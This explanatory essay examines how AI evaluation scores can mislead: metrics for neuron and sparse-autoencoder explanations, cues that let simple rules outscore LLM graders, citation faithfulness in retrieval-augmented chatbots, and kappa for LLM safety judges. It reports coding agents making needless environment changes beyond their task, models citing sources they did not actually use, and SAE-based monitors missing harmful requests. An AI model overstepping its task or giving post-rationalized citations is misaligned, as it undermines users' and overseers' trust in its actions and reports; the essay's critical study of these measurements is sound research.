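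*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a real example of an explanation that was too broad. The explanation was for a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many directions, each active on few inputs. The public database Neuronpedia described the feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts generated from that description never activated it. Texts generated from a narrower explanation, which named the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

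### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 existing evaluation methods fit one form. Each computes a score by comparing a neuron's activations with labels showing which inputs contain the concept. The methods differ in where the labels come from, which inputs they cover and which metric they use. This shared form let the researchers test 18 metrics on the same neurons and labels.

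Two tests check a metric by corrupting the labels of the correct concept for a neuron. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both tests. Each metric was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and then judged by how often its score fell by more than 0.001.

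They ran the tests in eight settings. Six used image models trained on everyday objects, scenes or birds, and two used units that predict particular words in the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. They also simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and activated on anything from half of all inputs to one in 10,000. A metric passed if its score fell more than 90% of the time on average in both tests, for both real and simulated neurons. The table gives the averages for real neurons.

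| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
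| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Mean activation difference is a neuron's average activation on inputs with a given concept minus its average on other inputs. Top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used in 2023 to score explanations of neurons in language models, takes half its inputs from those that activate the neuron most and half at random.

Results in some settings differed from the averages. On the output neurons of one scene classifier, F1 and IoU fell in only 57% of cases when labels were missing, and AUPRC fell in 84%. Only correlation and cosine similarity fell in more than 90% of cases in every setting. IoU and F1 also had an advantage in the two settings that used hidden neurons. The correct concepts for those neurons were unknown, so the test used the concept with the highest IoU for each neuron. Spoiling that concept's labels is very likely to lower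 IoU.

### Why AUC fails when a concept is rare

Suppose a neuron activates on 100 of 100,000 images. The correct explanation fits exactly those images, a broad one fits them and 100 others, and a narrow one fits only 50 of them. If activation is either on or off, the metrics' definitions give these scores.

| Metric | Correct | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
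| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.50 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Half of the images that fit the broad explanation don't activate the neuron, yet the explanation's AUC is almost perfect. Because the explanation gives only a yes or no for each image, AUC is the average of recall and specificity. Recall is 1. The 100 images wrongly included are only 0.1% of the 99,900 that don't activate the neuron, so specificity is 0.999. A monitor with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms for the same reason. If the neuron activated on a tenth of all images, doubling the number of images that fit the explanation would lower AUC by 0.056, which is easy to notice. AUC did pass both tests on the bird images, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of pictures, but sparse autoencoder features are often much rarer.

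Top-and-random sampling fails because it seldom includes the images that would expose the error. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, doubling the labels mislabels about one image in 1,000. A random sample of 25 images has only about a 2.5% chance of including one of those mislabeled images. In the paper's simulation of this case, the score fell in 2.7% of trials.

### How much does passing prove?

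Oikarinen and colleagues call passing the two tests "necessary (not sufficient)" for a reliable metric. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both, but it depends on a neuron's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a bird classifier, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to, cosine similarity's score for picking out correct explanations fell from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. Correlation's score didn't change, because correlation subtracts the average first.

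That scale comes from a separate experiment on units with known correct explanations. The experiment scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. Correlation did best across ten settings, averaging 0.88, and recall averaged 0.67.

Recall's result depended heavily on which wrong explanations were available. It scored 0.999 on an image classifier with 1,000 specific categories. Adding units and explanations for broader categories lowered its score to 0.08, while correlation's score fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. A study that tests recall only against unrelated explanations could therefore make recall appear to work almost perfectly.

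All of these metrics concern which inputs activate a unit, not how the unit then affects the model's output. An explanation could predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if switching the neuron off didn't change the output. Oikarinen and colleagues say that explanations of a unit's effects may need different methods.

### In defence of one-sided scores

Human studies usually measure recall because it is cheap. Raters need to label only the inputs that activate the neuron. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling a whole image dataset for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600 with three raters per image. Raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time in the paper's test. At that rate, if only one of 1,000 images contained a concept, a single rater would wrongly mark about 130 of the others.

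They showed raters mostly images that activated the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, a cheap image-and-text model, scored as likely to contain the concept. They then gave each image less weight the more they had favoured it in sampling, a correction that top-and-random sampling lacks. Combined with a better way to pool the raters' answers, this method cut the estimated cost of a study of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs from $108,000 to $720. The best of five explanation methods reached an average correlation of only 0.19. It also used SigLIP to write its explanations, which could have helped it, but it still came first when SigLIP was left out of the step that combined the ratings.

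A one-sided score is also useful if researchers report it with a second score that detects the error the first one misses. For example, they could measure recall with human raters and precision with generated inputs, then combine the two as F1. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that combining recall with AUC still failed the extra-labels test, because neither score detects when an explanation of a rare concept is too broad.

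In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked how many of the new texts also activated it. This check can reveal failures that interpretability scores miss. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" behaved this way, a monitor that relied on it would miss many harmful requests.

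People judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so the failures were not simply due to bad imitation. However, the study had to exclude about four fifths of the features sampled, many because they were too rare or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The result may not hold for the excluded features.

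### Citations that are correct but not faithful

Many chatbots search for documents, pass them to a language model and have it cite them in its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the statement, and citation recall is the share of statements with a correct citation. Both can be perfect even if the model answered from memory and then looked for a source that agreed.

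*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a page that confirms this without having used the page to answer. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

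In one experiment, researchers had Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, answer real Google queries from five retrieved documents. They then added a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

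The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measures how often the model cites a document after a phrase is added to it. The citation in the original answer may still have been faithful. The 55% figure has a further problem, because a model that has already cited a document may cite it again without any added phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same document without the added words. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, the model cited the altered version 79% to 90% of the time when any citation counted. The rate without the added words was 100%, because the test used documents that the model had cited. When only citations for the statement in question counted, the added words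 raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

The main test used relevant documents that the model had not cited for the statement, so their citation rate without added words was zero. Adding four words to a document led the model to cite it in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. In one case, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. With "Heath Ledger plays the" added to a summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

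Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the documents might reasonably cite the altered one, since it now contains some of the statement's words. They did not check by hand how often this alternative explanation fits. It seems weak for the cartoon summary, because the four added words don't say whom Ledger plays.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B as it answered one-fact questions. They copied internal activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one, and recorded which copies changed the model's tendency to add a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Strengthening the parts involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers, which suggests that citing is partly separate from answering.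 The questions followed simple templates, so longer answers may work differently.

A reader who only wants to check a fact may need nothing more than correct citations. Faithfulness matters when someone uses citations to find out why a system gave its answer, for example after it has recommended the wrong drug. One way to test faithfulness is to remove each document and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes reporting each document's influence on the answer separately from citation precision and recall.

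They reported an average citation F1 of 0.72 on 7,405 questions, but skipped the removal test there because it would have taken about eleven model runs per question. In a single worked example, seven uncited documents counted as influential. That number is not very informative by itself, because their method sets the threshold so that about half of the documents usually count. Like the deletion test for heatmaps, removal can also miss redundant evidence.

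## Can an interpretability score be high when nobody reads the explanation?

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many for people to explain or check. Researchers therefore have one language model write an explanation of each feature and another grade it. The grade is meant to show how well the explanation fits the feature. But Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that, on the gradings stored in the public database Neuronpedia, simple rules that ignore the explanation score higher than the language models that read it.

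### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues devised the method at OpenAI for single neurons of GPT-2 XL, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts through the network and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, it used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token (a word or part of a word) in some test texts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI's short summary of the project, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

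*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) added less compute-intensive tests for SAE features, in which the grading model (the scorer) answers yes or no. One of the paper's features activates on words such as "she" and "her". In a fuzzing test of this feature, the scorer should answer yes if "her" is marked in the text and no if "with" is marked instead.

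| Test | What the scorer sees besides the explanation | What it has to say | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A text | How strongly each token activates the feature | Correlation |
| Detection | A text | Whether the feature activates anywhere in it | Balanced accuracy or AUC |
| Fuzzing | A text with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the explanation | Balanced accuracy or AUC |

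Paulo and colleagues estimate that fuzzing 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 explanations. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is good evidence that the scores usually depend at least partly on the explanations.

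### What the metrics assume about the test items

A typical SAE feature activates on less than 0.01% of texts, so a random sample would contain almost no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore mixed the texts that activate a neuron most with random ones, the same mix that failed the extra-labels test for overly broad explanations. A correlation calculated on this mix is specific to it, and part of the correlation can come from telling the two kinds of text apart without knowing which word matters.

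Balanced accuracy avoids the problem that F1 had in R-Judge, because always answering yes earns only 0.5. But it is a valid test of an explanation only if activating and non-activating examples differ solely in whether the marked tokens activate the feature. If they also differ in the position or number of marks, a rule based on that difference can score well without using the explanation.

### Checking only the middle token

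Chen examined the 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A run usually has 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones. The activating examples are 17-token snippets cut around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token, the centre. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, so it nearly always marks the centre token.

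A non-activating example has no peak, so the software marks random positions. It resets its random number generator to the same value each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every example. They are almost never in the centre. The software also marks too many tokens, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the activating examples.

| Rule or scorer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yes if the centre token is marked | 0.979 |
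| Yes if the number of marks differs from the usual number in non-activating examples | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.864 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.812 |
| All stored language-model scorers | 0.838 |

The centre rule works for much the same reason that a central blob does well on gaze data. But Neuronpedia does not store which tokens the scorers saw marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. A wrong guess about the starting value would change only the positions of the marks in non-activating examples. If those positions were truly random, about a fifth of the non-activating examples would have a marked centre, and the centre rule would fall to 0.880. It would then beat the stored scorers on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the positions.

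Newer software still has the cue, but in a different place. Neuronpedia's later runs on Google's Gemma model use 127-token texts in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. The counting rule scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though on only 12 features. Chen also built test items with delphi, the package that Paulo and colleagues released. By default, delphi marks the same position in every non-activating example, and a rule that classifies any example with that position marked as non-activating scores 0.978. The package also reuses its random draw, so the model that wrote the explanation had already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test examples.

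None of this shows that the language models used the cue. To test that, Chen looked for items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, and found 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating examples with an unmarked centre, and rejected all five non-activating examples with a marked one. They seem to have ignored the centre cue, although 16 items are too few to be sure. It is less clear whether they used the counting rule. They did somewhat better on features where that rule also did better (a rank correlation of about 0.3), but features that activate sharply on one word may be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

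Nobody can tell from a score of 0.838 whether the explanation was read, because a rule that never reads it can score higher. The score may still come entirely from reading the explanation.

### Right text, wrong word

OpenAI's older simulation data contains a different cue. Suppose a neuron activates only on "her", and the two test texts are "I spoke with her" and "We ate some soup". The real activations are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0, 0, 0, 0. The correlation over all eight words splits exactly into a within-text part, which measures success at picking out the right word, and a between-text part, which measures success at picking out the right text.

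| Predicted activity | Correlation | Within texts | Between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on "her" | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| On every word of the first text | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| On the last word of both texts | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

The second prediction contains no information about words, yet it earns 0.38. In general,

$$r = r_b\sqrt{s\,\hat s} + r_w\sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat s)},$$

where *s* and *ŝ* are the shares of the variance in the real and predicted activations that lie between texts, *r_b* is the correlation between the texts' averages, and *r_w* is the correlation after subtracting those averages. A prediction that is constant within each text can score at most √*s*. In the example *s* is 1/7, so the limit is 0.38.

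Chen applied this to 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity on every word of those five texts, and no activity on the others, has an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's simulator, which uses the explanations, has an average correlation of 0.160. A prediction based only on each text's true average activation, without using its words, would reach 0.288.

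Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the files, so GPT-4 can't have used the rule to raise its score. But the split also affects comparisons between simulators. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.197 on the same neurons. It led GPT-4 by 0.037, of which 0.027 came from telling texts apart and only 0.010 from finding the right words. The lead disappeared when measured by rank correlation.

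### Texts cut at random

Chen removed the position cue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the peak activation could fall anywhere in the window. Most of the 49 features had five activating windows and five random ones. In the control, the simulator received a shuffled explanation, one that belonged to a different feature.

| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
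| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen using the real activations | 0.171 |

Both models clearly used the explanations. About 0.285 of Jev's score came from within texts, so Jev was mostly finding the right words. Llama's result is weaker because it did no better than the last rule in the table, although that rule has the unfair advantage of using the answers.

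Jev had averaged 0.478 on the stored snippets for the same features, and 44 of the 49 scored lower on the new windows. The new windows are also longer and contain a different mix of examples, so the centre cue may explain only part of the drop. The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. A test Chen had planned in advance did not show that the cue had reordered them, but the test was not sensitive. On artificial rankings, it detected the cue's effect every time only when the cue had a weight of 0.7 or more, so it could have missed a smaller reordering.

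The cue is more dangerous when someone trains a scorer on the stored snippets. Chen trained a small scorer this way, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features, compared with 0.438 for the same model trained without explanations. On the natural windows, the correlation for the version with explanations fell to 0.193.

Using natural windows does not address the marks in fuzzing. A rule based only on the marks can reach a balanced accuracy of at most (1 + TV)/2, where TV (the total variation distance) is 0 if both kinds of example have the same distribution of marks and 1 if they never share a pattern. Copying the marks of random activating examples onto the non-activating ones would make TV zero and limit every such rule to 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but has not built a test with it.

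### The same features, graded again

Even without such cues, a feature's score can depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, graded features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

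which compares the variance between features with the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. If the first is 0.01 and the second 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. They call anything below 0.5 poor. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
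| Random choice of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying, because a score shouldn't depend on which examples the software happened to draw. A score that changes with the collection of texts is more excusable, since a feature for programming terms may rarely activate on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between Pile and C4, two general collections that van der Ben and colleagues consider similar.

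Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, just rewording an explanation changed its fuzzing score. The two studies used different models, examples and metrics (the second used AUC for fuzzing), so a fuzzing score that was trustworthy in one setup may not be in another.

People often use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the procedure together explained more of the variance than the design did, for every metric and both models. That comparison favors the procedure because it combines four sources of variance and sets them against one. But for simulation on Pythia, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design for less than 7%. These shares are approximate, since the study used one scorer, one layer per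 model and at most 267 features per condition.

An average over hundreds of features is steadier than any single feature's score because random errors partly cancel. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. Low ICCs matter most to someone who selects individual features, for example to build a monitor for harmful requests. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features after a new random draw overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less.

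### Good scores for an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of control. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. The copies had learned nothing from text, so their features couldn't reflect learned concepts. Llama-3.1-70B then explained 100 features from each autoencoder and graded the explanations by fuzzing and detection.

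In many settings the random networks' AUCs were close to those of the trained ones, and on the largest, 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores overlapped. But when Heap and colleagues ran another control, replacing each token's input with fresh noise every time it appeared, the AUC dropped to near 0.5. The same software built the test items for this control, so cues in the marks alone probably don't explain the random networks' high scores.

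The likely reason is that a random network still processes a given word consistently. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model activated on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features are easy to explain correctly by naming the word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each token's share of the activity. A feature that activates on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

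Unlike the random models, the trained models also had features that responded to many different words and still had good explanations, but the average score didn't show them. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider in the smaller Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that the scores separated trained from random one-layer networks well.

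Fuzzing arguably worked as intended here, since it measures whether an explanation predicts where a feature activates, and "the word 'trainers'" does. But it is a mistake to cite a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found what a network learned. Comparing the average with the average for a random network would test that claim directly.

### Predicting activity is not predicting effects

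All three tests also leave out what a feature does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues tested this with ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later checked GPT-4's explanations by intervening on the neurons, and Paulo and colleagues cite it as showing that the usual scores do not capture how well an explanation predicts the effects of such interventions.

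Paulo and colleagues use their own version, in which they strengthen a feature while the model writes, then check whether the explanation fits the changed text. On a layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with higher fuzzing scores did slightly worse on this test. One feature had a detection score of only 0.6, because no simple description covered the texts that activated it. Strengthening it made the model write words related to reputation, but a team that kept only features with high detection scores would have discarded it.

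## What does agreement between raters prove when harm is rare and the raters are models?

Many safety scores depend on an LLM judge, and researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people or with other judges. They measure agreement with statistics from psychology and content analysis, most often Cohen's kappa. When harm is rare, two raters can agree on 98% of cases and still disagree about most of the cases that either calls harmful. If both raters are language models, even close agreement may come from a shared mistake.

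### How kappa subtracts chance

In content analysis, researchers write a codebook that defines, for example, what counts as a threat. Two people then apply it independently to the same texts. If they mostly agree, the researchers conclude that the instructions are clear enough for either person to code the rest. Their agreement is evidence only of reliability, because two coders can agree perfectly while following a bad definition of a threat.

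Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for the agreement that such coders would reach by luck. Suppose two raters read 1,000 chatbot transcripts. Both call 5 of them harmful, each calls 10 more harmful that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 975. Their raw agreement, *p_o*, is 0.98. Each rater calls 1.5% of transcripts harmful, so if they handed out labels at random at that rate, they would agree with probability

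$$p_e = 0.015^2 + 0.985^2 = 0.9705.$$

Perfect raters would beat chance by 1 − *p_e*, and these two beat it by *p_o* − *p_e*. Kappa is the ratio:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.98 - 0.9705}{1 - 0.9705} \approx 0.32.$$

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D_o*/*D_e*, where *D_o* is the observed disagreement and *D_e* is the disagreement expected after pooling and shuffling all the raters' labels. It also works with more than two raters. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) uses the kappa formula but, for two labels, always sets chance agreement at one half, which gives 2*p_o* − 1, where *p_o* is the observed agreement. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the two raters call harmful.

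The table compares the example with two others. In the middle column, raw agreement is the same but half the cases are harmful. In the last column, the first rater still flags 15 transcripts, but the second flags none.

| Statistic | Harm is rare | Half the cases are harmful | Second rater passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.323 | 0.960 | 0 |
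| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.324 | 0.960 | −0.007 |
| PABAK | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| AC1 | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Agreement on the harmful class | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0 |

PABAK and AC1 both go up when a rater who ignores the transcripts replaces one who reads them. PABAK is raw agreement rescaled, and AC1 approaches raw agreement as harm gets rarer because its estimate of chance agreement shrinks towards zero.

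For the last row, let *a* be the number of cases that both raters call harmful, *b* the number that only the first rater does, and *c* the number that only the second does. Agreement on the harmful class is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), or 10/30 in the example. This equals the F1 score with either rater's labels as the ground truth.

### Two reasons for a low kappa

The base rate alone can make kappa low. Norman, Rivera and Hughes found an extreme case in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 LLM judges. In RewardBench, one of the three benchmarks they used, a judge picks the better of two answers. The benchmark's own script shuffles the answers, but a standard program for loading the data always lists the better one first. With that program, the correct label is always "A", and kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappas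 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Less extreme imbalance has a similar effect. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. Its kappa against the correct labels is 0.89 if half the transcripts are harmful, 0.62 if 1% are, and 0.15 if 0.1% are.

But a low kappa can also reflect real disagreement that raw agreement hides. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, had three small models label a medical chatbot's answers. One label recorded whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist, and few answers did. Qwen agreed with Llama on 96.22% of answers and with OLMo on 96.24%, but kappa was 0.000 for the first pair and 0.375 for the second. Llama had probably given nearly every answer the same label. PABAK would be 0.92 for both pairs, so it would not show this difference.

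Liu and colleagues interpret their average kappa of 0.118 as real disagreement, and that disagreement affected their conclusions. In OLMo's ratings, patients who wrote with few details got more advice to seek medical care than patients who wrote with many, while in Qwen's ratings of the same answers, they got less. Both differences were statistically significant.

Both explanations apply in the example of 1,000 transcripts. The raters split on 20 of the 25 transcripts that anyone flagged, which is a real disagreement, and the low base rate makes those 20 count heavily. The low base rate also makes kappa imprecise. If the raters had flagged 8 of the same transcripts and each flagged 7 more alone, kappa would be 0.53 instead of 0.32.

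### When researchers blame the base rate

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents overstep their task, for example by changing files that nobody mentioned. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores four of the eleven kinds of misbehaviour. To check the judge, three people labelled 200 agent runs, and their majority label counted as correct.

| What the judge looks for | Agreement with people | Kappa |
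|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong files, or too few | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Failing to do what the user asked | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Needless changes to the computing environment | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Wasting computing resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

Do and colleagues attribute the kappas below zero mostly to the rarity of violations, but rarity is only part of the explanation. If both columns describe the same 200 runs, the published figures for Gemini and two other judges are consistent only if people found one run with needless environment changes and three with wasted resources. Gemini flagged 14 runs for environment changes and 10 for wasted resources, and people had flagged none of them. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with people more often, on 99.5% of runs for environment changes and 98.5% for wasted resources.

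This judge produced the benchmark's finding that one agent made needless environment changes in 53% of its system tasks. The human raters may have missed some violations, since most disagreements involved very long logs. But four confirmed cases are too few to show that the judge can recognise a violation. If its 14 environment flags had included the one environment violation that the human raters found, kappa would have been about 0.13.

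In Khandelwal's *ADVERSABENCH* (2026), "pass" is the rare label. Three LLM judges decided whether attack prompts had made a small model fail, and nearly all had. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of prompts, with kappas from −0.05 to −0.11. Khandelwal calls kappa unreliable under such skew and instead reports how often the panel split: never on reasoning, on 13% of tool-use prompts and on 33% of instruction-following prompts. These rates show where the judges disagree, which kappa can't. But the judges cast seven pass votes in total, on seven different prompts, so no two of them ever passed the same response. (The pairwise agreement figures fit 30 prompts, while the split rates fit the 45 that the paper gives.)

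In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) report PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa, on the grounds that kappa drops sharply when one label dominates. Two people compared 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 92% of them, for an AC1 of 0.918. They both called 183 pairs equivalent, so they agreed on only one of the other 17. If all 16 disagreements were between "equivalent" and another label, kappa for equivalent versus not equivalent would be at most 0.10.

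The high AC1 is defensible here because Zhao and colleagues wanted to confirm that most of the pairs were equivalent, and they were. It would not support a claim that the annotators can identify the few that were not. Skewed labels also don't always produce a low kappa. On another set of 100 pairs, the annotators agreed on every pair even though 91 had the same label, so kappa would be 1.

### Choosing kappa because harm is rare

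Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, chose kappa over F1 on the grounds that it is robust to class imbalance. They are partly right, since a judge that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of zero. But kappa still changes with the base rate, so readers can't directly compare kappas from studies with different base rates.

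Researchers working with clinicians wrote seven yes-or-no criteria for judging replies to users who show signs of psychosis, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two people rated 64 replies on all seven criteria, reaching a kappa of 0.80 with each other, and then settled their differences by discussion. When models rated the replies, their kappa with this consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

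Gemini probably falls further short of a human rater than the small gap between its kappa and the people's 0.80 suggests. The people's kappa measures agreement between two individuals, while the judges' kappas measure agreement with a consensus. Whenever the two people differed, the consensus matched one of them, so on average each person disagreed with the consensus half as often as with the other person. A person's kappa against the consensus would therefore be near 0.90, though this comparison favours the people because they helped to form the consensus.

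An overall kappa can also hide differences between criteria. Suppose replies meet one criterion 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and two raters answer at random at those rates. Kappa is 0 on each criterion but 0.64 on the two combined, because both raters say "yes" more often to the first. Separate kappas for each criterion are more useful. A majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion.

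### Exact match of 0.849, kappa of 0.511

The best-known benchmark Norman and colleagues used is MT-Bench, where a judge reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges, but it was only 0.511, even though the model matched the human label on 84.9% of comparisons. The average gap between raw agreement and kappa was 39 percentage points. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they say raise the agreement expected by chance.

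The kappa formula gives a way to check this. Solved for chance agreement, it gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.849 - 0.511}{1 - 0.511} \approx 0.69.$$

With balanced labels, chance agreement would be 0.50 for two options and 0.33 for three. The paper uses one third as MT-Bench's chance level, which would make Gemini's kappa about 0.77. If two raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are balanced. The shuffled version of RewardBench has balanced labels, and its average gap of about 10 points was the smallest of the three benchmarks.

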